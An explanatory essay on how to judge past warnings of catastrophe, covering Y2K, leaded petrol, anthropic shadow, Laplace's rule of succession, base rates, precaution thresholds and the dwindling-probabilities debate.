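Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits, so 2000 would look like 1900. This flaw, known as the year 2000 bug or Y2K, threatened anything that calculated with dates. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, reported that most affected American industries had started repairs too late. It compared the industries' reports on their own progress to students grading their own tests. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost of preparation at about $300 billion. Only minor problems occurred when 2000 arrived.

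The people who had led the effort thought it had clearly averted a crisis. The committee called its final report *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted* (2000). Bruce McConnell, who directed an international coordinating centre set up under the United Nations, said that without the repairs the bug would have "significantly disrupted everyday life in many parts of the world" (USINFO, 2000). An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing journal, credited even the media hype with stimulating so much progress in the last six months.

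Sceptics pointed to the places that had done little repair work. The Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported that in September 1999 the same Senate committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing countries. This prediction was useful because those countries had done less to prevent the bug from causing harm. Yet countries that had largely ignored the problem had little more trouble than those that had worked hard on it, as even a defender of the repairs conceded in The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000).

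The defender's explanation was that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. That is plausible, but it doesn't fit Italy, or South Korea, which The Conversation names as another country that sceptics cite. The committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, instead said that the press had underreported failures abroad because people were embarrassed to admit them, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. The Gambia did have major problems on the night, which Rankin, in *Rankin On Thursday*, a New Zealand column, takes as proof that the bug was real. A supplier that fixed a widely sold program would also have protected customers who did nothing themselves.

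In *An echo of Y2K* (2009), the economist John Quiggin described a test that avoids comparing rich countries with poor ones. He wrote that many organisations began their financial year 2000 in April or July 1999, well before they had finished their repairs, and that none had serious trouble. Differences in dependence on computers can't explain that result. It mostly concerns accounting software, though, so it is weaker evidence about equipment with the date fault built into its hardware.

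This evidence suggests that the bug was real but that the predicted breakdown was unlikely even with far less preparation. Organisations had options between repairing everything in advance and repairing nothing. Small firms and schools often waited and fixed what broke, as Quiggin recalls in *Y2K*, while programmers in large organisations found and removed many bugs. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) judges that most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. He also notes that, in contrast to climate change, there was almost no peer-reviewed research on how serious the problem was. Anyone comparing warnings by the quality of their evidence could have seen that difference in 1999.

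Whether Y2K counts as a false alarm therefore depends on the warning. A programmer who warned that a company's billing system would fail unless somebody repaired it was probably right, but a commentator who predicted that ordinary life would collapse regardless of any repairs was wrong. Peter Huber of the Manhattan Institute mocks the second kind of warning in *The Bug That Didn't Bark*, and proposes as a general law that by the time a television newsreader can explain a coming technical disaster, engineers already have the fix. But he concedes that the old code did have to be fixed. If engineers usually prevent the disasters that newsreaders predict, many of those failed predictions are not false alarms in the strict sense.

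People can excuse almost any failed warning by claiming that somebody averted the harm, so that claim needs its own evidence. People must have acted early enough and on a large enough scale to matter, and places where nobody acted should have fared worse. Y2K fits the first requirement well but the second rather poorly.

### Missed hazards

American companies began selling petrol with added lead in 1923. The next year, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning and dozens more fell ill, and newspapers covered the story. At a conference called by the Surgeon General in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from exhausts would poison the public slowly, without anybody noticing. A government committee then tested garage workers and drivers, and reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. The United States began phasing out leaded petrol only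 in the 1970s, after the fuel had exposed generations of children to lead, which damages the brain.

The 1920s warning about leaded petrol was correct, but it is easy to leave out of a list of panics. The alarm faded while the harm continued, and people now remember leaded petrol as a pollution problem rather than as a case in which a prediction of harm came true.

Some missed hazards had no warning. Companies had been making the chemicals that damage the ozone layer for more than forty years before anyone foresaw the damage. A case like that doesn't belong in a count of warnings. It belongs with the two technologies in the invented table of 1,000 that were harmful but drew no warning. It is evidence about how likely a technology is to be safe when nobody has warned about it, not about how far to trust a warning.

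The reply to the coffee example therefore needs a small amendment. It compares the number of panics with the number of ignored dangers, but only the dangers that somebody warned about affect the share of warnings that come true. Leaded petrol was one of these, so it counts against the sceptic's rule of thumb. The forty years of silence about the ozone layer count instead against the belief that a technology is safe if nobody has complained.

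### Warnings that were partly right

The coffee story is also flawed because the people who feared coffee had a point. Charles II tried to close England's coffee houses in 1675 because he thought people plotted and spread slander there, but he backed down within days. His brother lost the throne in the revolution of 1688, and historians often connect coffee-house politics with that revolution and with the French Revolution a century later.

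In *the doomers were right*, the pseudonymous blogger algon33 makes the same observation about many supposedly foolish fears. Machines did put textile workers out of work. Books did lead educated people to memorise less, and few can now recite an epic poem. Algon33 also claims that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, which is much too strong, since plenty of people still read them. The essay extends the argument to morals. People who opposed easier divorce, for instance, predicted changes in family life that did follow, and those changes were harmful by their own standards.

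Such a warning can be partly right in two ways. The harm may be real but smaller than some people feared, as with the textile machines, which cost weavers their livelihoods but didn't cause permanent mass unemployment. Or the predicted change may happen without later generations regarding it as a serious harm, as with the decline of memorisation among people who had grown up with books and valued other skills. A coder can record whether the change happened separately from whether it was judged harmful, and should say whose values that judgement reflects.

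Judging warnings correct too readily would make the count useless. Every widely used technology changes something, and somebody will have disliked the change in advance. If any such change vindicates a warning, hardly any warning can fail. The size of the harm therefore needs its own score, as it did with acid rain.

### Verdicts that changed

In 1980, the saccharin warning would have looked true to anyone counting false alarms, because scientists didn't yet know that the rat result doesn't apply to people. In 2000, the National Toxicology Program removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens and Congress repealed the warning label, so the warning now counts as a false alarm.

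Henderson's warning about leaded petrol proved correct, but somebody counting in 1930 could have cited an official committee and scored it as a false alarm, and that score would have looked reasonable for decades. This error is especially likely with slow harms, because the public and researchers both stop looking before the damage is measurable. A recent warning about low doses over a lifetime can't be judged reliably yet, even if an equally recent warning of sudden disaster can.

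Every verdict in a count therefore needs a date. A researcher can also leave recent warnings of slow harm undecided, or wait several decades before judging, as Mazur did. The drawback of waiting is that the warnings with the firmest verdicts are the oldest, and they concern technologies and institutions least like today's.

### Warnings that would leave no witnesses

None of these corrections helps with a warning of human extinction, because if it came true nobody would be left to record it. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* concludes that failed doomsday predictions offer no reassurance. The essay notes that people can only find themselves in a world that hasn't ended, so for all anyone knows, people who predict doomsday may be reliable.

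The idea comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*. They ask what a historical record can reveal about a catastrophe that might have killed everyone who could read it. In their simplest model, P is the probability of the catastrophe in some past period, and Q is the probability that humanity survives if it happens. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the catastrophe is in the past of somebody alive today:

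P(catastrophe in the past, given survivors) = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose a huge volcanic eruption had a 50% chance of happening and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving one. The formula gives 0.05 ÷ 0.55, so survivors would find an eruption in their past only about 9% of the time. The real probability is 5.5 times as high. This gap is larger for deadlier events. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history.

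They apply this mainly to natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, where scientists estimate frequencies from traces on Earth. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had struck in the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater. Astronomers can partly avoid the problem by counting asteroids instead of craters. An earlier paper, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005), makes a similar point about cosmic disasters that would destroy the planet. It tries to avoid the problem by using the ages of planets, and concludes that such disasters strike a given place less than once in a billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that if observers are equally likely to evolve on a planet whenever it formed, as Tegmark and Bostrom assume, then Earth's formation date gives no information about the rate of catastrophe.

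Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the idea that survivors need to correct their count of past eruptions. He accepts that survivors will tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and he shows that the two effects cancel.

Suppose the volcano's chance of erupting is either 50% or 5%, and humanity survives one eruption in ten. Humanity is alive at the end of the period 55% of the time if the chance is 50%, and 95.5% of the time if it is 5%, so being alive favours the lower chance by a factor of about 1.74. Among the histories in which humanity survives, 90.9% have no eruption if the chance is 50%, and 99.5% if it is 5%. Finding no eruption therefore favours the lower chance by a further factor of only about 1.09. The two factors multiply to 1.9. A Martian who had watched Earth from safety would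 get the same answer by dividing 95% by 50%.

On this account, survivors can learn little more from the empty record, but the mistake is to forget what they have already learned from being alive. Thomas compares this with fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. A catch of only large fish is no evidence about small ones, because the size of the holes has nothing to do with what lives in the pond, whereas the existence of survivors does depend on how often the volcano erupts.

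A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* reached the same result with a coin and a tile that might be painted red if the coin lands heads. People who see an unpainted tile will have had fewer heads than average, yet they should still estimate the coin's bias from the heads they counted. The essayist replied that a person can see either colour of tile, whereas nobody can observe being dead. Thomas answers this kind of objection by arguing that beliefs should depend on the evidence people have, not on evidence they could have had. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, another forum essay, also finds the ordinary estimate "probably ok after all", though its writer worries about disagreeing with so many clever people. Thomas admits that people still disagree about whether the number of people who ever live should affect these probabilities, but his argument is stronger.

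If he is right, Caplan can count civilisation's survival as evidence that disasters are rare. The strength of that evidence depends on how many real dangers people have survived. If there had been ten occasions with a 5% chance of extinction each, humanity would have survived them all about 60% of the time. Surviving all ten is therefore compatible with a risk that most people would find alarming. The evidence is weak because there are so few trials, and it would be just as weak for an observer on Mars. People also learn little about a new technology from surviving quite different dangers.

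Even if Ćirković and colleagues are right, their argument is no defense for failed warnings of smaller disasters. Someone who predicted an age of famine in 1964 predicted an event that billions of people would survive. If a disaster had a 50% chance of happening, and people had a 99% chance of surviving it to read the record, the formula changes the estimate by a factor of only about 1.005. People can count famines, reactor accidents and pandemics in the ordinary way. These smaller disasters also provide evidence about larger ones, because something capable of killing everybody would often be expected to kill a great many people first, and those events would leave witnesses.

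### One list under three rules

Twelve well-known warnings show how much the coding rule matters. Under the first rule, a coder checks only whether the harm happened as the warning described it. The second rule adds the condition about preventive action from the definition of a false alarm, and a case is undecided if nobody can tell whether it meets that condition. Under the third rule, any real harm of the predicted kind, however small, makes a warning true.

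| Warning | As worded | Allowing for prevention | Any real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's coal will run out and its industry collapse (1865) | False | False | False |
| Machines will cost textile workers their livelihoods (1810s) | True | True | True |
| Leaded petrol will poison the public (1925) | True | True | True |
| Bombers will wipe out European civilisation in the next war (1932) | False | False | True |
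| Thalidomide causes birth defects (1961) | True | True | True |
| The world is entering an age of famine (1964) | False | Undecided | True |
| Aerosol gases will severely deplete the ozone layer worldwide (1974) | False | Averted | True |
| Saccharin gives people bladder cancer (1977) | False | False | False |
| Electrical wiring causes cancer (1979) | False | False | False |
| Acid rain will kill forests across the eastern United States (about 1980) | False | Undecided | True |
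| The MMR vaccine causes autism (1998) | False | False | False |
| The year 2000 bug will bring ordinary life to a halt (1999) | False | Undecided | True |
| **False alarms** | **9 of 12 (75%)** | **5 of 12 (42%)** | **4 of 12 (33%)** |

The famine warning is undecided because plant breeders and governments were working to prevent famine, and their new varieties of wheat and rice greatly increased harvests. The acid rain warning is undecided because in 1990 Congress ordered power stations to cut their sulphur emissions. If all three undecided warnings would have failed anyway, the middle figure rises from 42% to 67%.

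These twelve warnings are not a random sample, so none of the percentages can serve as a base rate. Adding asbestos and tobacco, two true warnings that governments were slow to act on, would lower the first figure from 75% to 64% without changing any of the twelve verdicts.

The choice of class matters as much as the choice of rule. Five of the twelve warnings concern a direct danger to health: leaded petrol, thalidomide, saccharin, wiring and the vaccine. Three of these five are false alarms under every rule. Four others predicted the breakdown of a whole society: coal, bombers, famine and the year 2000 bug. All four are false as worded, but only two are clearly false alarms once the coder allows for prevention, and only coal is false under the most lenient rule. Sceptics and advocates may therefore agree on every historical fact about these catastrophe warnings and still disagree on whether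 100% or 25% of them were false alarms.

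## Turning a track record into a probability

Using the share of past warnings that came true as the probability for a new one fails when none of them did. Green and Armstrong found no accurate forecast among the 26 they examined. A probability of zero would mean that no forecast of environmental catastrophe could ever come true. No later evidence could change that, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero.

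The usual remedy is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. If s of n past warnings came true, then:

probability that the next one comes true = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The effect is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (translated in 1902), leads up to the rule with an urn that holds either two white balls or one white and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times. That result is certain if both balls are white and has a 1 in 4 chance if only one is, so the odds are now 4 to 1 that both are white. The chance that a third draw is white is therefore 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 90%. With warnings, the unknown is the rate at which a certain kind comes true. Laplace's method treats every rate from 0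 to 100% as equally likely at first, weights each by how well it predicts the record, and averages them, which gives the formula above.

Mazur's 18 true warnings out of 31 give 19/33, or about 58%. Green and Armstrong's 0 of 26 gives 1/28, or about 3.6%, and Rode and Fischbeck's 0 of 48 gives 1/50, or 2%. One disputed verdict affects Green and Armstrong's estimate far more than Mazur's. If Gelman is right about radon, their record becomes 1 of 26 and the estimate doubles to 7.1%. Changing two of Mazur's verdicts, as Hansen and Tickner's classification would, raises his estimate only from 58% to 64%.

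The rule is for someone who knows only the count. Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what makes the sun rise. Similarly, a programmer who has found the date fault in a billing system learns little from statistics about failed prophecies.

### How high the true rate could be

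A run of failures also sets a rough upper limit on the rate at which warnings come true. If that rate is p and the warnings are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) sets this chance at 5% and solves for p, which comes to about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is about 12% for the 26 forecasts and about 6% for the 48. If more than about 6% of such forecasts came true, the chance of 48 failures in a row would be less than 5%.

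The shortcut is slightly inaccurate for small samples. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on medical trials with few patients, uses the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That lowers the 12% to 10.9% and hardly changes the 6%.

It would be a mistake to use these upper limits as estimates. When drug companies apply the rule of three to a side effect that never appeared in their trials, the result can make it look more common than it is, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. A drug tested on 30 people would get a limit of 10% for every side effect that nobody saw, including those that affect one person in a million.

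A count of zero harms is also only as reliable as the search for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. We can be sure that a forecast of civilisation collapsing by 2000 was wrong, because nobody could have missed the collapse. Slow poisoning is easier to miss, as leaded petrol showed, so finding no harm is weaker evidence against a forecast of it.

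Both calculations assume the failures are independent, but some of the 48 are not, because the same people repeated the same prediction with new dates. Suppose only ten of the forecasts are independent. The record is then 0 of 10, the rule of succession gives 1/12, or about 8%, and the exact upper limit rises to 26%. Ten is a made-up number, but the true number must be below 48.

Caplan's argument that humanity is very unlikely to have been lucky a million times in a row has the same weakness. A commenter on Econlib, which published his essay, replied that people gained the power to cause enormous disasters only recently, so the first 999,995 times involved no luck. Taken literally, that leaves five relevant trials. The rule of succession puts the chance of disaster on the next trial at about one in a million after a million safe trials, and at 14% after five.

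### Why the starting assumption matters so much

Suppose one person thinks 1 in 50 forecasts of climate apocalypse come true, and another thinks 1 in 10,000 do. If 48 forecasts were independent, they would all fail about 38% of the time at the first rate and 99.5% of the time at the second. The record therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of only 2.6, although the two rates differ by a factor of 200. Someone who found one rate much more plausible beforehand will still find it more plausible afterwards.

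Longer records help only slowly. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) requires 299 failures in a row to conclude, with a 5% error rate, that a probability is below 1%. It would take more than 3,300 failures to favour a probability of 1 in 10,000 over one of 1 in 1,000 by a factor of 20. Nobody has a list of apocalyptic forecasts that long, and most of the entries on such a list would be repeats.

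Laplace's assumption that all rates are equally likely is one possible prior. A common alternative adds half a success and half a failure to the record instead of one of each, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. In 1932, the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane reserved some probability for the event never happening. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) corrects an error in his formula. The last column below uses the corrected version, with half the initial weight on "never" and the other half spread evenly across all rates, as in Laplace's rule.

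| Record | Laplace's rule | Adding halves | Half the weight on "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 31 | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| 0 of 26 | 3.6% | 1.9% | 0.13% |
| 0 of 48 | 2% | 1% | 0.04% |
| 0 of 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 0.7% |

The choice of prior doesn't affect Mazur's count, because one success refutes "never", but it changes the answer for the 48 failures by a factor of 50. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) makes the general point that the prior matters especially when the true probability is around 1/n or smaller, and serious catastrophes may well be that rare.

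Laplace's rule isn't neutral here either. It gives rates below 1 in 10,000 an initial weight of only 0.01%, and 48 failures raise that to about 0.5%. *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events* (2016) shows that an observer whose prior has very little weight near zero can need a huge amount of data to accept that a rare event is rare. A sceptic could therefore fairly object that the 2% is too high. But that objection relies on a view about how the world works, so the sceptic could no longer claim that the record alone shows the probability to be tiny.

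### The rate of catastrophes themselves

That view could come from the history of catastrophes instead of the history of warnings. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world's population at the time. Since 1500, 11 events have killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. The rate for events that killed 10% was about 0.2% a year, which he converts into a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years.

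The first figure matches the estimate from the 48 failed forecasts only by coincidence. Steinhardt measures how often catastrophes happen, from any cause and whether or not anybody predicted them, while the rule of succession estimates how often a forecast comes true. If people made twice as many forecasts and all the extra ones were baseless, the share that came true would halve, but the world would be no safer. Steinhardt's figure is also a rate per year, not per forecast. At 2% a year, the chance of at least one such catastrophe in 25 years is about 40%, so somebody who read "2% of forecasts come true" as "a 2% chance of catastrophe" could be badly wrong.

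Steinhardt's rate also has problems. The number of recorded catastrophes rises in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. He concludes that older records are probably incomplete, so the true rate may be higher than 2%. But the period since about 1960 has been unusually calm. He also wonders whether risk should be measured per year, since the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the previous 1,900 years. If risk grew with the economy, catastrophes should now be much more frequent, but he doesn't see that in the data.

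Steinhardt finds no past technology that caused a catastrophe of this size, and infers that newness alone shouldn't raise an estimate far above the base rate. He looks instead for features that a technology shares with past causes of mass death, such as the ability to copy itself, as germs do, or to act in coordinated groups, as armies do. This is sensible, but his finding depends partly on how the lists classify events. A world war fought with bombers and machine guns counts as a war, so a technology can contribute to millions of deaths without being listed as their cause. Steinhardt himself stresses that many catastrophes had several causes.

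### A warning as a diagnostic test

Neither kind of rate shows whether a warning is evidence of harm. To judge that, it helps to treat a warning like a medical test, which can miss sick people and give positive results for healthy ones. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 technologies are harmful, and people warn about 40 of the harmful ones and 160 of the harmless ones.

| Invented example | Warning | No warning | Total |
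|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 160 | 790 | 950 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the technologies with a warning, 20% are harmful, compared with 1.25% of those without one (10 of 800). A technology with a warning is therefore 16 times as likely to be harmful, even though four in five warnings are false. A doctor would value a cheap test that performed this well, and would follow a positive result with a better test before operating.

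Now suppose that 200 of the 1,000 technologies are harmful, and that people still warn about 40 harmful and 160 harmless ones. In this second world, 20% of the technologies with a warning are harmful, and so are 20% of those without one (160 of 800), so a warning is no evidence of harm. A researcher who collected only warnings would find 40 true and 160 false in both worlds, and couldn't tell which world the list came from.

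The published counts don't include the rate of harm among technologies that nobody warned about. For Mazur's health warnings, a rough guess at that rate is enough. Hardly anyone believes that 58% of the technologies that escaped controversy were harmful, so the warnings he studied were probably informative. A guess doesn't help with the two counts of catastrophe forecasts. None of those forecasts came true, and if no catastrophe came from an unexpected source either, both rates are zero and comparing them can't show whether the forecasts were informative.

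### Always dismissing warnings

In the first invented world, someone who ignores every warning and calls all 1,000 technologies harmless is right 95% of the time, but misses all 50 harmful ones. Someone who believes every warning, and trusts every technology without one, is right about only 830, or 83%, but catches 40 of the harmful ones. The first person's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it would be the same whether or not a technology was harmful.

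In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander describes people who follow rules that are nearly always right. A security guard at a pillow shop comes to assume that every noise is the wind and stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but his employer could replace him with a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it. Alexander's futurist likewise denies that any invention will change anything.

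Alexander also explains why institutions might fill up with such people. He imagines an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest experts sometimes tell the queen that the lava looks odd. She punishes them when nothing happens and promotes their confident colleagues, who secretly consult a rock. After 500 years only the rock's followers are left, and then the volcano erupts. At those odds, an expert who never gave a warning would have a 61% chance of a perfect record over the 500 years.

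The other danger is double counting. Someone who is 99.9% sure that a threat isn't real may ask several experts, hear them all agree, and become 99.999% sure, a hundredfold increase in the odds. If the experts were only repeating the general rule, the listener has counted it twice and should have stayed at 99.9%. A commentator who dismisses a new warning because such warnings are usually wrong is also repeating the base rate, which a listener may already have taken into account.

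*Rock is Strong*, a reply to Alexander, doubts that rules of this kind are as accurate as he suggests. To be right 99.9% of the time, a columnist who debunks strange ideas would have to write a thousand columns with only one mistake. A futurist who gave every big change almost no chance would score terribly as soon as one happened, if someone scored the stated probabilities. It adds that experts who agree with a rule still provide some evidence, because they confirm that the case belongs in the class the rule covers. These corrections to Alexander's numbers are fair, but a rule that is right only 95% of the time, as in the table, can be just as uninformative.

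### Adding evidence about the case

A reader can start from the track record and adjust for the evidence instead of dismissing the new warning. The 48 failed forecasts give a starting probability of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. If a new forecast rests on a measured effect with a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds rise to 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability. The same evidence raises the 8% based on ten independent stories to 48%, but raises the 0.04% in the last column of the earlier table only to 0.4%. Laplace made the general point that the more extraordinary an event is, the stronger the proof it needs. Raising a forecast from 2% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 49, and raising one from 0.04% to 50% takes a ratio of about 2,500.

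### When a precaution is worth its cost

The earlier example of a $1 precaution against a $100 loss follows a general rule. On average, a precaution pays when:

probability of harm × loss the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution

Dividing the cost by the loss gives the action threshold, the lowest probability at which the precaution is worthwhile.

False alarms add to the cost of acting on warnings. In the first invented world, suppose that a precaution costs $1 million per technology and prevents a $10 million loss if the technology is harmful, so the threshold is 10%. Acting on all 200 warnings costs $200 million and prevents $400 million in losses, a net saving of $200 million, even though $160 million is spent on harmless technologies. If each precaution cost $3 million, the threshold would be 30%, and acting on the same warnings would produce a net loss of $200 million.

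The decision to take a precaution has to weigh the harm it can do as well as its cost. Parents who refused the MMR vaccine for fear of autism left their children exposed to measles. Delaying a useful technology deprives people of its benefits, and repeated alarms may, as Thierer fears, make people ignore the next one. *Rock is Strong* describes a port where merchants keep cancelling voyages because forecasters keep warning of hurricanes. If a warning means a 2% chance of a hurricane, the port may do better to ignore it, but at 20%, ignoring it could be disastrous. The essay adds that the calculation is very different if the hurricane would kill everyone.

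Two of the essay's examples involve similar probabilities but opposite decisions. A family doctor who never orders tests might miss two curable cancers among the 160,000 patients in her career, or one in 80,000. Testing everybody would be expensive, frighten many healthy people and lead to needless treatment, so the essay defends her decision not to test. A former lifeguard commented that the chance of someone drowning at any given glance was about 1 in 100,000. Lifeguards still look every 15 to 30 seconds, because a glance takes almost no effort and a drowning swimmer who goes unnoticed dies.

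The choice of prior hardly matters for precautions with a high threshold. After 48 failed forecasts, the estimated chance of harm is 2% or 0.04%, depending on the prior, and both are too low to justify a precaution that is worthwhile only above 10%. But if a precaution costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent, the threshold is 0.1%, which falls between the two estimates. Two people who agree about every past forecast can then reasonably disagree about whether to act. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would settle their disagreement, because it would raise even the lower estimate to 0.4%, which is above the threshold.

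## Estimating the probability of a long causal chain

A track record gives a starting probability for a warning without any look at how the harm would come about. The structural argument instead concerns the steps of the predicted story. A formula known as the chain rule gives the probability that they all happen:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A longer chain adds one factor for each step, and each factor is conditional on all the steps before it.

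For the toxicologist's warning that a new pesticide will ruin the world's harvests to come true, five things would have to happen. Farmers in most countries would have to adopt the pesticide, it would have to persist in the soil, and the residue would have to stunt crops. Governments would have to fail to ban it in time, and farmers would have to be unable to make up the loss with other crops or other land. The third factor is the chance that this pesticide's residue stunts crops when farmers everywhere use the product and it stays in the soil for years, not the chance that a typical pesticide's residue does. If each of the five steps has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has a chance of about 17%.

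| Chance of each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 79% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 8% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% | 0.02% |

If each of ten steps has a 90% probability, multiplying them gives 35% for the whole chain. At 80% per step, the result is 11%. Two people can easily disagree in good faith by ten percentage points about each step. Their estimates for the whole chain can then differ by a factor of three with ten steps and a factor of 17 with 24.

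An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. If the residue visibly stunts crops, farmers will complain and governments will have a reason to ban the pesticide. Anyone who estimates the chance that governments fail to ban it without taking the stunted crops into account will therefore overstate the danger.

### Dwindling probabilities

A much-discussed case for distrusting long chains comes from the philosophy of religion. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), the Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that historical evidence can't make the central Christian doctrines very probable, because the argument needs too many steps. Timothy and Lydia McGrew, in "The Argument from Miracles: A Cumulative Case for the Resurrection of Jesus of Nazareth" (2009), list six of them: that God exists, that God would want to make some revelation to humanity, that Jesus's teachings can sensibly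 be extended to the central doctrines, that Jesus rose from the dead, that God thereby endorsed his teachings, and that the extended teachings are true.

Plantinga gave each step a probability that he considered generous and multiplied them. The product shrinks with each uncertain step, an effect he called the principle of dwindling probabilities. The McGrews report his result as just over 21%. Richard Swinburne, the philosopher whose historical argument was Plantinga's main target, reports it as 35% in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*. The steps would have to average 77% to give the lower figure and 84% to give the higher one. Under either figure, Plantinga thought each step was fairly likely but the whole story was improbable.

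Swinburne replied that this product is the probability that every step is true, whereas the conclusion may be true even if some steps are false. For any single step:

P(conclusion) = P(conclusion given the step) × P(step) + P(conclusion given no step) × P(no step)

Multiplying the probabilities along one route leaves out the chance that the conclusion is true even if a step on that route is false, so the product is only a lower limit on the conclusion's probability. Plantinga acknowledged this, but Swinburne complains that Plantinga took it no further. Leaving out that chance matters less for steps that the conclusion requires. Christianity can't be true if God doesn't exist, and a pesticide can't ruin harvests if nobody uses it. But the pesticide could ruin harvests without persisting in the soil, for example by killing the insects that pollinate crops.

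Swinburne also denies that a long chain has to end in a low probability. Suppose somebody takes 90 widgets at random from a batch of 100 and finds them all red. He thinks 90% is a reasonable probability that the whole batch is red. Each of the last ten widgets then has about a 99% chance of being red, given that all the ones before it are. Laplace's rule of succession gives the same result. The probability is 91/92 for the next widget, 92/93 for the one after that, and so on, and the ten fractions multiply to 91/101, or about 90%. The product stays high because each red widget is further evidence that the factory makes them all red.

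The philosopher William Lane Craig gives a scientific example in Biola University's *problem of dwindling probabilities*. Most astronomers think that Cygnus X-1, a source of flickering X-rays, is a black hole. That conclusion depends on a series of hypotheses, such as one about the object's size and another that rules out a neutron star. Craig says that if each hypothesis had a 90% probability, their combined probability would soon fall too low for anyone to accept the conclusion, so Plantinga's argument must be wrong. But the arithmetic is correct, and six such steps would still leave a probability of 53%. Astronomers are probably much more than 90% sure of most of the steps, since the same observations can support several of them.

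The McGrews object to the order in which Plantinga considers the evidence. They imagine someone who has never heard of Alvin Plantinga and who, one morning, would think it unlikely that a philosopher with exactly his name and career existed. That evening, the person receives an email from him. Plantinga can't have sent it unless he exists, so at any one time his existence must be at least as probable as his having sent the email. But the email raises both probabilities, so it would be absurd to cap the evening's probability that he sent it at the morning's probability that he existed. The McGrews argue that evidence for the resurrection is likewise evidence for God, so nobody can settle the probability that God exists before considering that evidence.

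Plantinga defended his approach in *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities* (2006). The McGrews quote his example of an agnostic who gives God's existence a 50% chance and must therefore give the resurrection at most about 50%. They accept that this holds within a single set of probabilities, but not that the 50% should stay fixed once the historical evidence is considered. Craig writes in Reasonable Faith's *#691 Problem of Dwindling Probabilities* that Plantinga agreed with Timothy McGrew's analysis and said he had objected only to Swinburne's original formulation.

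The philosopher Thomas Crisp later revived a version of the argument. He claimed that nobody can say how likely the historical evidence would be if some god or other existed, so it can't do much to raise the probability that one does. Lydia McGrew's *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (2018) answers with another email, this time from a Croatian to someone who has never heard of Croatia. The recipient has no idea how likely Croatians are to write to strangers about philosophy. The email is still excellent evidence that the sender, and therefore Croatia, exists. Its strength as evidence depends only on the ratio between the probability of receiving it if they exist and the probability if they don't, and it would be far less likely to arrive if they didn't.

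The point about order also applies to warnings. Suppose the toxicologist gives the pesticide only a 20% chance of persisting in the soil, and later crops fail in fields that farmers last sprayed three years ago, while unsprayed fields nearby do well. That observation concerns the third step, but it is also strong evidence for the second. A critic who still insists that the chain can't be more than 20% likely is making the morning-and-evening mistake, because the 20% estimate for persistence predates the crop failures.

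### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and reasoning, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a way of making almost anything look improbable by multiplying the estimated probabilities of many steps. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his account, in which people estimate later steps without properly assuming that the earlier ones have happened, ignore other routes to the same result, and avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%. A motivated sceptic can also keep adding steps to lower the estimate.

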